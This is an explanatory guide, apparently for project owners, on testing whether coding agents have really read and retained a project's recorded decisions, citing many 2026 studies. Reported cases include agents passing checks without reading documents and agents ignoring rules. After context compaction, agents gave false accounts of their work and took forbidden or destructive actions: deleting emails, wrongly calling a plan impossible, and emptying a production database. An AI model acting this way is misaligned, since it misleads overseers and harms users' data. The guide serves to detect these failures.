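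Dillon and Varanasi built eight tasks of this kind for an invented analytics application in *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026). In one, the agent must add a button for exporting data. The team requires every export to go through an audit log, which records who took what. The code contains a function for this, but nothing in the code shows that using it is compulsory. Another page still uses a date selector that the team has retired, and the agent may be tempted to copy it. For each decision, a program searches the agent's changes for the correct pattern and for the tempting mistake.

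Dillon and Varanasi, who work for the company that makes Brief, tested Claude Code with and without the product, which retrieves a team's recorded decisions. Claude Code earned 46 per cent of the points when it had only the code and 95 per cent with Brief. In the runs with Brief, the agent also received a detailed specification and advice during the work, so the recorded decisions may not explain the whole gap. Dillon and Varanasi say that Claude Code followed every decision that was visible in the code, but their results list three visible decisions that it broke at least once. The tasks are more useful as a model for writing traps than as a measure of Brief.

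Pandey tested handoff notes with three traps: a reverted change that an agent might reintroduce, an approach the team had abandoned, and a next step vague enough that an agent might guess it wrong. In the first run, every agent avoided every trap, including one that had received no note. Pandey declared the run void because the warnings were in source code comments that all the agents could read.

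After Pandey removed the leak, the agents' results differed on only one of the three traps. The agent with a proper Handover note avoided reintroducing a pricing bug, while the agent with a misleading summary and the agent with no note both brought it back. With one scenario and one trial per condition, that difference could easily be chance, and Pandey calls the study a pilot. The void run is more useful because it shows that every trap should also be tried on an agent that hasn't seen the notes. If that agent avoids the trap too, a pass isn't evidence that an agent has read them.

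An owner should also confirm that the test can tell right from wrong. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, does this by writing two throwaway versions of a program that differ only in the decision at issue, then keeping a test input only if the two versions give different results. Applied to the retry limit, the method would work like this:

1. Write one version of the module with a limit of 7 and another with a limit of 3.
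2. Connect both to a fake service that fails twice and then works. Both versions succeed, so this test is useless.
3. Make the fake service fail five times before it works. The version with a limit of 7 succeeds and the other gives up, so this test can detect the mistake.

Ordinary tests often miss such differences. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for programs whose requirements left a decision open, and 42.7 per cent of the sets contained no test that could distinguish the two options. A returning agent could therefore set the wrong retry limit and still pass all the booking service's existing tests.

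The main objection to trap tasks is that they take more time and money than questions and cover few facts. Dillon and Varanasi's tasks each covered two or three decisions, and a run without Brief took about five minutes and cost about 50 cents. Preparing a test is a bigger burden than running it, because the owner has to invent a trap, try it on an unprepared agent and confirm that the test works. In that time, the owner could ask about dozens of facts. A failure is also harder to interpret than a wrong answer, because an agent that adds a cache may have missed the decision, forgotten it or thought it didn't apply.

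The reply is that a trap tests whether the agent uses what it knows, which a question can't establish. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents series of tasks in which later steps depended on earlier sessions, such as buying a stand to fit a television they had already bought. Agents that scored almost perfectly on established recall tests completed few of these tasks.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested memories that later events had made invalid. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers checked for each outdated memory in three ways, which an owner could adapt:

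| Type of check | Example from the study | Version for the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Does the user still cycle to work? | Has the table migration run? |
| Assume the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance | Since the migration is next, write the plan for it |
| Give an ordinary task | Suggest a commute for this week | Get the database ready for the new release |

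The best system the researchers tested handled only 55.2 per cent of these queries correctly, and models often retrieved the new information without acting on it. The study tested personal assistants, using models as old as GPT-4o-mini, so the figure may not apply to current coding agents. The booking service's agent would also have a harder job in one respect, because the news about the migration is in the database, not in anything it has been told.

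Neither study shows that passing one trap predicts good work afterwards. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for coding agents, notes that such tools still lack a benchmark that plants known failed approaches in projects and counts how often agents repeat them. Until someone builds one, it makes sense to use traps only for the few decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as the one about the cache, and questions for the rest.

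An owner can also avoid much of the effort of testing by using the agent's real first step as the test. At the booking service, the owner could give the agent a copy of the database, tell it to continue from the status file and watch what it does first. A careful agent will check the database to see which migrations have run before it runs one, then report that the status file is wrong. This works even if the owner hasn't heard about the migration, because the agent gets the answer from the database.

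## How an agent can pass without reading or understanding

An agent that correctly gives the booking service's retry limit as 7 may have read the status file, seen the number somewhere else or guessed. People who use the four approaches disagree first about what such an answer proves. Those who rely on questions and read-backs usually take it as evidence that the agent is prepared. Those who check logs object that the agent may never have opened the file, and those who set trap tasks object that it may be unable to use what it recites. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the question is badly chosen, because an unprepared agent then has several ways to get it right.

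### Guessing from convention

If the booking service's retry limit were 3, as it is in most projects, the owner would learn almost nothing from a correct answer, because an agent that had read no documents would probably also say 3. Asking for the limit is a useful check only because the real limit is 7. An owner should therefore ask about points on which the project departs from usual practice.

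*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that an agent can follow many of a project's rules without reading them. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, turns the contribution guidelines of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. The researchers gave agents the web address of a project's guidelines and told them to read these before fixing a bug. In one of the two harnesses tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash retrieved text from the guidelines in only 0.4 per cent of its runs, yet it complied with 53.9 per cent of the rules that applied. Nearly all of this compliance must have come from general habits or from copying the surrounding code.

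Some rules are much harder to guess. The web framework Django calls for the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a full stop, while most projects call for the imperative ("Add", not "Added") and no full stop. Django also requires an issue number in the message, which Flask, another web framework, prohibits. An agent that gets these right has probably seen either the rule or some earlier commits.

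### Knowing a public project already

An agent may also answer from its training data if the project is public. Suppose the company had published the booking service's code two years ago. If the owner asks which module sends the confirmation emails, the agent might answer correctly without opening a file. "What did we change last week, and why?" is a better question, because last week's changes can't have been in the training data.

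Agents sometimes claim this kind of familiarity themselves. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for open-source projects. They changed names in the code, deleted most of the documentation and cut off network access, partly to make it harder for models to reproduce memorised tests. They examined 675 runs by Codex on 225 projects. In five of the runs they quote, the agent mentioned that it knew the project or its tests before it had opened any of the code. In one, on the PyJWT library, it wrote, "I could leverage what I know from the upstream tests."

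Pasternak and colleagues don't treat these remarks as proof of prior knowledge, because the remarks show only what the agent claimed. That caution is sensible, since agents make false claims about what they have read and so may also be wrong about what they remember. The agent had also already looked at file lists or project settings, and may have identified the project from those.

A more direct test is to see what a model can produce without the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* with the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which all come from well-known public projects. They gave each model a problem's identifier and part of its description, revealed more of the description in rounds, and had experts look for details that the model hadn't yet been told. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65 per cent of the problems. Some of this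 may have been inference, since a model can often guess from a clear bug report which file is at fault. Inference is a less likely explanation for the 18 per cent or more of problems on which models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code did. They rewrote the problem descriptions, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and changed names, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The share of problems that agents solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered it the most. On 110 problems newer than the model tested, the disguise did not change the share solved, so it had probably removed familiar cues rather than made the problems harder.

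Prior knowledge also caused a problem when Dang and colleagues built SWE-CC. They used a Claude model to collect the rules from each project's documentation, but its output included rules from pages it hadn't read, so they required it to retrieve each page or record that it had failed to. An owner could require the same of a returning agent and check its account against the log.

### Finding the answer in the question

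The question "Do you understand that we dropped caching because it caused double bookings?" is a useless check because any agent can say yes. Asking it may help by putting the decision in the agent's context, but the owner is then briefing the agent, not testing it. The owner could instead ask, "Which past decisions limit how we can speed up the calendar?"

Professional benchmarks have had the same fault. According to *SWE-Bench+* (2024), some bug reports in SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, clearly give the solution in their text or comments. One report about SymPy, a mathematics library, contained the exact code for the fix, so a model could copy it and appear to have solved the problem.

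### Finding the answer in another file

Suppose an old settings file also gives the retry limit as 7. An agent that has read only that file will answer the owner's question correctly. Whether this is a false pass depends on what the owner wanted to know. The agent does know the limit, but the owner would be wrong to conclude that it had read the whole status file, and it may not know about the cache or the migration.

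The owner can prevent this by searching the project for the answer before using the question. If the limit appears elsewhere, "What did we decide about caching, and why?" would better test whether the agent has read the status file, provided the reason appears only there. Code comments are easy to overlook, and Pandey had to void a trial of handoff notes because of them.

Sometimes the answer has to appear in more than one place. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives the history of another agent's first ten steps on a bug and must identify the relevant code. Because the history may already mention the right files, the researchers group the problems by whether it does, to compare how well models do with and without that help. An owner could likewise mark the questions an agent could answer from the code and give more weight to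 the others.

### Searching for one line

An agent asked for the retry limit can search the project for "retry", get back line 70 of the status file and answer 7. It has read only one of the file's 120 lines. Like the agent that reread only the start of a file and output the required sentence, it has done what was asked without reading the rest.

The agent knew to search for "retry" because the word was in the question. The owner could leave it out and ask, "What in the status file should affect the new payments module?" To answer well, the agent has to look through the file and decide what matters, which should include the retry limit. The answer is harder to grade, and the agent could still miss something, but searching for one word is unlikely to be enough.

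An agent's work can also make it seem to have read more than it did. In one run that Pasternak and colleagues describe, the agent was writing tests for minisketch, a library with eight similar files that each handle numbers of a different size. The agent's tests covered all eight sizes, but it had worked from the shared code and the project's settings without opening any of the eight files. The tests may have been good, but someone who saw only the tests could easily have assumed that the agent had read the files. In 15.3 per cent of all 675 runs, the researchers found evidence that the agent had left relevant code unread or knowingly left out something it should have tested.

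### Reciting without being able to apply

An agent can also read the whole status file and correctly answer "What did we decide about caching, and why?", yet fail to recognise a cache when nobody calls it one. Suppose someone later suggests letting each visitor's browser keep a copy of the calendar for five minutes. The agent agrees, and two people book the same slot because one of them was looking at an old copy. The owner could have tested for this by describing the browser idea, without using the word "cache", and asking the agent whether it was safe.

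With a human colleague, the first question might have been enough. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why the same inference is riskier with a model. They represent a person's or model's understanding of a concept as a function *f*, which sorts examples into those that fit the concept and those that don't. The correct function is *f*\*. A short test *S* works for people if

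*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every question *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

A test of a concept works only if anyone who gets its questions right would get everything else about the concept right too. This is roughly true of people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can go wrong in ways that people don't, it may pass the test and still misunderstand the concept (*f* ≠ *f*\*). The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

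The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model first had to define a concept. If the definition was correct, they checked whether the model could recognise examples of the concept, produce one, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that followed it, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

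| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure score | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Their score for recognising examples is their error rate doubled, so a score of 1 means they did no better than tossing a coin.

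Asking an agent more questions about the same decision may help only a little. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring models to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on ten further questions. Varying the type of task may be more useful, for example by asking the agent for its own plan to speed up the calendar as well as its opinion of someone else's plan.

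These results don't carry over directly to the booking service. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the concepts were unrelated to software. The argument also applies only to concepts, and the retry limit is a single fact. An agent that knows the limit is 7 has nothing more to understand about it. The caching decision is more like a concept, because the agent has to work out which new proposals it covers.

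### Ignorance or neglect

When an agent breaks a rule, the owner needs to know whether it never saw the rule or saw it and didn't follow it. Dang and colleagues can partly separate these cases because they tested agents in two conditions. In one, agents had to fetch the guidelines from the web. In the other, the researchers put all the project's rules in a local file and told the agent to read it first. Each of four models worked on 500 bugs in each condition with each of two harnesses, for a total of 8,000 runs.

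Agents often broke the rules even when they fixed the bug. In successful runs where agents had to fetch the guidelines, they broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied, or 34.1 per cent. The true share is probably higher, because the 22.6 includes rules that the checking programs couldn't settle from the record. Across all runs in that condition, agents broke 43.1 per cent of the rules that the programs could settle.

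Many agents hadn't seen the rules. Agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9 per cent of runs and received any of the text in 12.6 per cent. Some attempts failed, for instance because the harness cut off the output. When the rules were in a local file, agents opened them in 91.6 per cent of runs and compliance rose by about 9 percentage points, but they still broke about a third of the rules.

GPT-5.6 Luna provides the clearest evidence that agents break rules for reasons other than not having seen them. In one harness, it opened the local file in every run and received all of it, but still broke 32.4 per cent of the applicable rules. The record doesn't show whether it forgot those rules, misunderstood them, thought they didn't apply or decided not to follow them. Nobody asked the agents to state the rules, so the study also can't show how many would have passed a recall test.

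The results for particular kinds of rule, averaged over the four models in the same harness, are easier to interpret:

| Kind of rule | Compliance when agents had to fetch the guidelines | Compliance with the rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Descriptions of changes and releases | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 15.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming style | 84.0% | 85.1% |

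Agents followed most commit rules once they had them, so many of the earlier failures probably happened because the agents didn't know the rules. They followed programming style rules almost as well without seeing them, so style is a poor test of whether an agent has read the rules. Low compliance with rules on the use of AI isn't necessarily neglect, because some of these rules require a human to certify that they have read and understood the change, and an agent can't do that for them.

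The checking programs also make mistakes. A model wrote them, and two engineers who reviewed a sample of 150 accepted an estimated 87 per cent. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern.

### Taking the documents away

Trying a trap task on an agent that hasn't seen the notes shows whether the trap works, and the same control exposes many bad questions:

1. Start a fresh session with the same model, but without the status file or any notes or history from earlier sessions.
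2. Ask the questions exactly as the returning agent will receive them, and tell the agent to guess if it doesn't know.
3. Repeat this a few times, because one wrong guess doesn't show that a question is hard to guess.
4. Discard the questions that the agent gets right.

If the agent has no access to the project, a correct answer must come from convention, prior knowledge, luck or the wording of the question. The owner can then repeat this control, giving the agent everything except the status file and the old notes, to also reveal answers that appear in other files. Neither control will detect an agent that searches for one line or recites a decision without being able to apply it, because that agent does have the document. To detect these failures, the owner needs to check the log for searches and set a task that requires applying the decision.

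Before coding agents existed, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) found in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* that models given only the question or only the passage often did surprisingly well on several popular reading tests.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, used the same control to build a benchmark of questions about code. They chose less popular projects, which models were less likely to remember, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer each draft question without access to the project. Another model compared the answers with a reference answer and scored them. Because some models score higher than others overall, the researchers converted each score to *z*, its distance from that model's own average in standard deviations. The difficulty of a question *q* was then

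difficulty(*q*) = −(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃) / 3.

A question that all three models answered unusually well had a low difficulty, and the researchers dropped it. People checked and revised the questions and reference answers, and the final benchmark has 260 questions from 26 projects. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on them with and without access to the code:

| Score | Without the project | With the project |
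|---|---|---|
| Correctness (out of 10) | 3.34 | 7.34 |
| Completeness (out of 10) | 2.74 | 7.36 |
| Relevance (out of 10) | 8.65 | 8.88 |
| Clarity (out of 10) | 8.12 | 9.03 |
| Reasoning (out of 10) | 4.84 | 8.06 |
| Total (out of 50) | 27.69 | 40.67 |

The 13-point gap is partly due to the method, since the researchers had removed questions that this model and two others could answer without the project. But GPT-4.1, which played no part in the filtering, also gained almost 10 points from access to the code. The answers Claude wrote without seeing any code scored almost as high for relevance and clarity as its informed ones, but much lower for correctness. A project owner who judges a read-back by how sensible it sounds could therefore easily pass an agent that has read nothing.

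Lyu and colleagues also found that models did best on questions about where something is in the code and worse on questions about why the developers designed it that way. Questions about reasons are therefore probably more demanding, though an agent may also fail them because nobody wrote the reason down.

For that reason, the owner should give the returning agent a way to say that it can't find an answer. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers questions about a game world using only a note written by an earlier player. The model can choose "the note does not say" as an answer, so the researchers can tell a missing fact from a wrong one. At the booking service, the same option would help the owner tell a gap in the status file from a mistake by the agent. The agent in the control should still guess, because the control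 tests which answers an agent can guess.

### Whether looking things up is enough

Some people would say that an agent that searches for the retry limit and finds it hasn't cheated. It looked up a fact it needed and got it right, which is how most programmers work. Reading all 20 documents first would take time and fill the agent's context with text it may never need. On this view, a check that penalises searching measures memory instead of the ability to find things, which the work depends on.

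Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. When they disguised the projects in a question-answering test, DeepSeek-v4-Flash's average score barely changed, from 72.97 to 72.42. It made up for the unfamiliar names by exploring more, taking about 35 actions per question instead of 24. In their case study of a Django bug, an agent took 217 actions in the disguised project and 37 in the original, but arrived at the same fix.

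An agent can't look up a constraint it doesn't know exists. It will notice if it needs the name of a database table, but it can write a retry limit of 3 without realizing that it is missing something, because 3 is a normal value and the code will run. Few agents would stop to check which tense Django uses for commit messages. An agent that plans a cache might search the documents for "cache" and find the earlier decision about it, but one that thinks of the same idea as "saving the calendar in the browser" might not.

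In SWE-CC, most runs made no attempt to fetch the guidelines even after an explicit instruction, which suggests that telling agents to look isn't always enough. Agents varied widely, though. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6 per cent of its runs in one harness, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6 per cent. When the guidelines were in a local file, most agents opened them, so making a document easy to reach may solve much of the problem.

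Each side is right about some of the facts. The owner can leave the agent to look up a fact such as a table's name, because lacking it will stop the work or make the agent search. But an agent that doesn't know about the retry limit or the caching decision can carry on without noticing. It makes sense to put those in the instruction file, which the harness loads at launch, and to use the check's few questions on them.

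## How long a passed check stays valid

Suppose an agent at the booking service passes its check at nine in the morning by correctly giving the retry limit, the reason for dropping the cache and the state of the table migration. If it is still working at three in the afternoon, that pass may no longer be valid, either because the agent has lost what it knew or because someone has changed the project. Asking the same questions again would reveal lost knowledge, but it wouldn't reveal a change to the project unless the owner had also updated the answer key.

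### How an agent loses what it knew

Harnesses often discard tool results first. According to Rapoport, Claude Code clears older tool outputs, then summarises the conversation if it still needs room. Zeph (2026), an open-source agent, can also clear old output it treats as low-value after a session has been idle for a while, so an agent may lose text while nobody is using the agent.

Compaction removes more, and it is more likely to drop some kinds of information than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness's instructions were to keep constraints in the summaries. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping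 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73.

The researchers also examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 35.9 per cent of those about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The booking service's ban on caching is in the last group, so it is at particular risk if the owner mentioned it only in conversation. If the ban is also in the status file, the agent can read it again, but only if it thinks to check there.

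An agent that works well after compaction may still have lost its rules. For the two models with the largest context windows, compacting more often barely changed the task scores. In a test from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. The agent complied at first. Compaction then dropped the condition, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

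An agent can also lose a plan. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent had found a way to fix text copied from a terminal but hadn't yet written the code. After compaction it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that there was no way to do what it had originally planned. The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction:

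| Model | What happened to the history | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The harness's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | The researchers' own method | 24 of 35 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | The harness's default summary | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | A version of the researchers' method | 14 of 20 |

This is a single case, and the researchers were testing their own product. Their method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, whereas the default summariser was not given the private reasoning in which the agent had stated its decision. An owner who asks for a read-back at least gets the plan into visible text, but a summary can still distort it, so saving the plan in a file would protect it better.

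### A study of ageing agents

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, measured how agents with memory systems decline over many sessions, using ten memory systems and six models. In the main experiments, a program generated histories of 50 sessions, with the facts to remember in the first eight. The researchers tested the agents at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and scored the answers by fixed rules rather than with a model.

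They distinguish four kinds of ageing. The table gives results for GPT-6-luna with three of the memory systems:

| Kind of ageing | Measure | Full history, searched when needed | Notes the model manages itself | A summary the model keeps rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression: rewriting drops details | Facts missing from memory at the end | 0% | 9% | 56% |
| Interference: similar facts crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 3 points | 21 points |
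| Revision: the agent uses an old value after a change | Changed facts answered with another version | 54% | 6% | 13% |
| Maintenance: an event such as a change of model removes knowledge | Extra facts lost after a switch to GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 18% | 24% |

No system did best on everything. An agent that kept the whole history lost no facts but often retrieved the wrong one. The rewritten summary, the system closest to compaction, lost over half the facts. A long history was not the main problem for newer models. With all 50 sessions in context, GPT-6-luna answered 94 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

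The agents gave little sign of what they had lost. Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent may keep answering fluently after it has lost the exact value. As similar facts accumulated, GPT-4o-mini rarely said that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The prompt discouraged it from admitting ignorance, which probably made this worse. But agents also did worse when they had to use a fact in a task, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, than when the researchers asked for it directly. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

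The percentages come from simulated conversations with assistants, so they may not apply to an agent editing code. The lack of warning probably does apply, since Factory's agents also gave well-organised answers with missing details after compaction. An owner therefore can't rely on the agent hesitating as a sign that it needs another check.

### Testing a summary before using it

The best time to test a summary is before the harness removes the original messages, because they can still supply the correct answers. Zeph has an optional probe that does this. The code in its zeph-memory package works as follows:

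1. A model reads the messages that compaction would remove, with each tool output cut to 500 characters. It writes up to five questions with expected answers, covering the same four types as Factory's.
2. A model answers the questions from the summary alone, and writes "UNKNOWN" if the summary doesn't contain the answer.
3. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing its words with those of the expected answer.
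4. The program averages the scores within each type and then across the types.
5. At 0.6 or above, compaction goes ahead. From 0.35 up to 0.6, it goes ahead and the program logs a warning. Below 0.35, the program refuses the summary and keeps the original messages.

The probe is off by default. If it takes longer than 15 seconds or produces fewer than two questions, compaction goes ahead without a verdict.

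The thresholds are lenient. A summary that leaves out the reason for dropping the cache but keeps everything else the questions cover scores 0 on one type of question and 1 on the other three. Its average is 0.75, so it passes. A summary that fails two types completely scores 0.5 and still replaces the history. Zeph's manual recommends a pass mark of 0.75 to 0.80 for coding sessions, but gives no test results to support this range or the default.

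The scoring is a bigger problem. Let *E* be the set of words in the expected answer and *A* the set in the actual answer, leaving out words of fewer than three characters. If both sets contain words and the answer isn't a refusal such as "UNKNOWN", the score is in effect

score = |*E* ∩ *A*| / min(|*E*|, |*A*|).

This rule accepts different wording, but it gives some strange results for the booking service:

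| Expected answer | Answer from the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | The retry limit is 7 | 0 |
| We dropped caching because it caused double bookings | Caching | 1 |

The program discards both "7" and "3" as too short, then treats the two empty sets as a perfect match. In the last row, the only word in the answer also appears in the expected answer, so the answer gets full marks without giving the reason. The sequence of steps is sound and an owner could keep it, but they should compare numbers exactly and have a model or a person grade the reasons.

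### When the project changes

If someone changes a file after an agent has read it, Claude Code's harness blocks the agent from writing to that file and prompts it to read the file again. This guard compares versions of the same file. As Rapoport points out, it therefore doesn't help when an agent reads a value in one file and writes it into another. At the booking service, an agent could read a retry limit of 7 in a settings file and write it into a new module after a colleague had changed the setting to 5.

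The guard also doesn't cover commands whose effect has changed. In another of Rapoport's experiments, the agent read a settings file that pointed a cleanup script at the development database. Switching branches then pointed the script at the production database, and the user asked for a routine cleanup. Sonnet 5 emptied the production database in 10 of 12 runs. Opus 5 emptied it in 5, though it then restored the data from the project's change history, which wouldn't normally contain a real database. In the other 7 runs, Opus read the settings again just before running the script, saw the change and stopped.

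Sometimes the agent can avoid relying on a remembered value. When Rapoport asked for a script containing a secret key, Sonnet usually wrote one that looked up the key each time it ran. Similarly, a module that reads the retry limit from the settings would stay correct after the limit changed.

### When to check again

The four obvious times for a repeat check differ in what they can catch and what they cost:

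| When to check | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| After compaction | Facts, rules and plans missing from the summary | A few questions, or reloading the status file |
| After outside commits | Changes to files the agent has read | Reading the changes or the files again |
| Before an irreversible step | A change in the facts that the step depends on | One query, plus the work of deciding which facts matter |
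| At fixed intervals | Any change or loss the check covers, but possibly too late | A cost that rises with the length of the session, even if nothing has changed |

There is good evidence that agents lose knowledge when their context is compacted, but nobody seems to have tested whether questioning them afterwards prevents mistakes. Questioning them after every compaction would add little expense or delay. *TraceLab* (2026) found compaction in 9.7 per cent of 4,265 coding sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. Across all sessions, that is about one compaction for every three. According to Zeph's manual, its probe costs 0.1 to 0.3 cents with a small model and takes one to three seconds. Reloading the few lines that matter may be better, because it restores the knowledge instead of only testing for it.

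**After outside commits.** Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested several ways of handling files that change after an agent reads them. Agents used a set of documents to answer 40 questions, and the researchers changed the relevant text just after each agent read it.

| Response to the change | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct, GLM 5.2 | Correct, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens compared with doing nothing |
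|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | – |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 3–10% more |
| No answer allowed until the agent had seen the change | 36 | 31 | 38 | 60–83% more |
| Automatic repair of the text in the agent's context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 5–15% fewer |

The alert helped mainly when the agent then read the file again. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it did, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. So it makes more sense to require a fresh read than to announce that something has changed. Automatic repair, the researchers' own system, did best, but it doesn't correct summaries or plans the agent has already based on the old text. None of these methods would detect the booking service's migration if it changed only the database.

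The strongest evidence is for checking again just before an irreversible step. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on booking clinic appointments on a website where the clinic's location changed after the agent had seen it. The agent succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks with no help at the confirmation step, in 2 with a reminder to check the original page, and in 15 when the confirmation step displayed the current location. In a separate task, approving insurance claims, Opus checked without help and succeeded in all 10 attempts. Whether an agent checks without help may therefore depend on the setting, but showing it the current value is much safer than reminding it to look.

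In *When Nothing Announces the Change*, Ren and Zhang (2026) tested agents that reuse answers from earlier sessions, such as which account to pay when reimbursing a friend. When the researchers changed the underlying data without notice, the success rate of agents that trusted their stored answers fell from 83.4 to 18.4 per cent, and these agents carried out 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target. For agents that first checked the facts behind each stored answer, the success rate fell only from 80.7 to 70.6 per cent, and they made one such mistake. People had written these checks in advance for each type of task.

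Ren and Zhang also compare the costs of trusting an answer, checking it and working it out again. Ignoring the small cost of reusing an answer, let *p* be the chance that it is out of date, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is, *V* the cost of checking and *S* the cost of working it out again. Trusting the answer costs *pL* on average and checking it costs *V* + *pS*, so checking is worthwhile when

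*L* > *S* + *V*/*p*.

Suppose a check takes one minute, working out the next step again takes 20, and the chance of a change is 5 per cent. The check is then worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes. Repeating the table migration could easily waste a day, but a mistake in a comment would take seconds to fix.

The evidence is mostly against rechecking at fixed intervals. When changes came at random times, one version of Ren and Zhang's method scored 19 percentage points higher than giving memories a fixed expiry time, at 40 to 48 per cent lower cost. People mostly choose intervals by convention, and no experiment supports gzkit's limits of 24 and 72 hours. Frequent checks can also become a formality, as with the agent that reread only a few lines of its rules.

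A general instruction to verify everything before acting wouldn't remove the need to choose what to check, because an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of, as *BlindToChange* (2026) points out in a study of facts about the world. At the booking service, the owner could instead set up a hook that, whenever the agent tries to run a migration, adds a list of the migrations already run on the database to the agent's context.

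## How much confidence a pass should give

An agent can skip several documents and still pass a check, because a few questions cover only a few documents. A short check takes the owner of the booking service minutes and might save a day's work. But a pass proves little, and making an agent read more costs money without clearly improving its work.

### The chance of a false pass

Suppose the owner picks a document at random for each question, and may pick the same one twice. Let *f* be the share of documents the agent hasn't read. Let *r* be its chance of correctly answering a question on a document it has read, and *g* its chance on one it hasn't, whether by guessing or finding the answer elsewhere.

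A question falls on a read document with chance 1 − *f*, and the agent then gets it right with chance *r*. It falls on an unread document with chance *f*, and the agent then gets it right with chance *g*. The chance of one correct answer is therefore (1 − *f*)*r* + *fg*, and the chance that all *q* answers are correct is

((1 − *f*)*r* + *fg*)^*q*.

For an agent that has skipped documents, this is the chance of a false pass. Suppose the agent at the booking service has skipped 4 of the 20 documents, so *f* is 0.2. If *r* is 1 and *g* is 0.1, its chance of getting one question right is 0.8 + 0.02, or 0.82.

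| Number of questions | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 15 | 5.1% |
| 16 | 4.2% |

This agent would pass a five-question check more than a third of the time, and the owner would need sixteen questions to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Engineers use the same arithmetic to check that a storage company still holds a customer's files. The customer asks the server to prove that it has a few randomly chosen pieces. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives the chance that a server passes after corrupting a fraction *β* of the data as (1 − *β*)^*l*, where *l* is the number of pieces checked. This is the formula above with *r* = 1 and *g* = 0. In an example from *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, checking 460 random blocks of a 10,000-block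 file detects corruption of 1 per cent of the blocks more than 99 per cent of the time.

The number of questions needed depends on the share of material the agent skipped and hardly at all on the total. Sixteen questions would also be enough for 2,000 documents if the agent had skipped a fifth of them. A small gap takes many more questions to find, and the owner would need 66 if the agent had skipped only one of the 20 documents.

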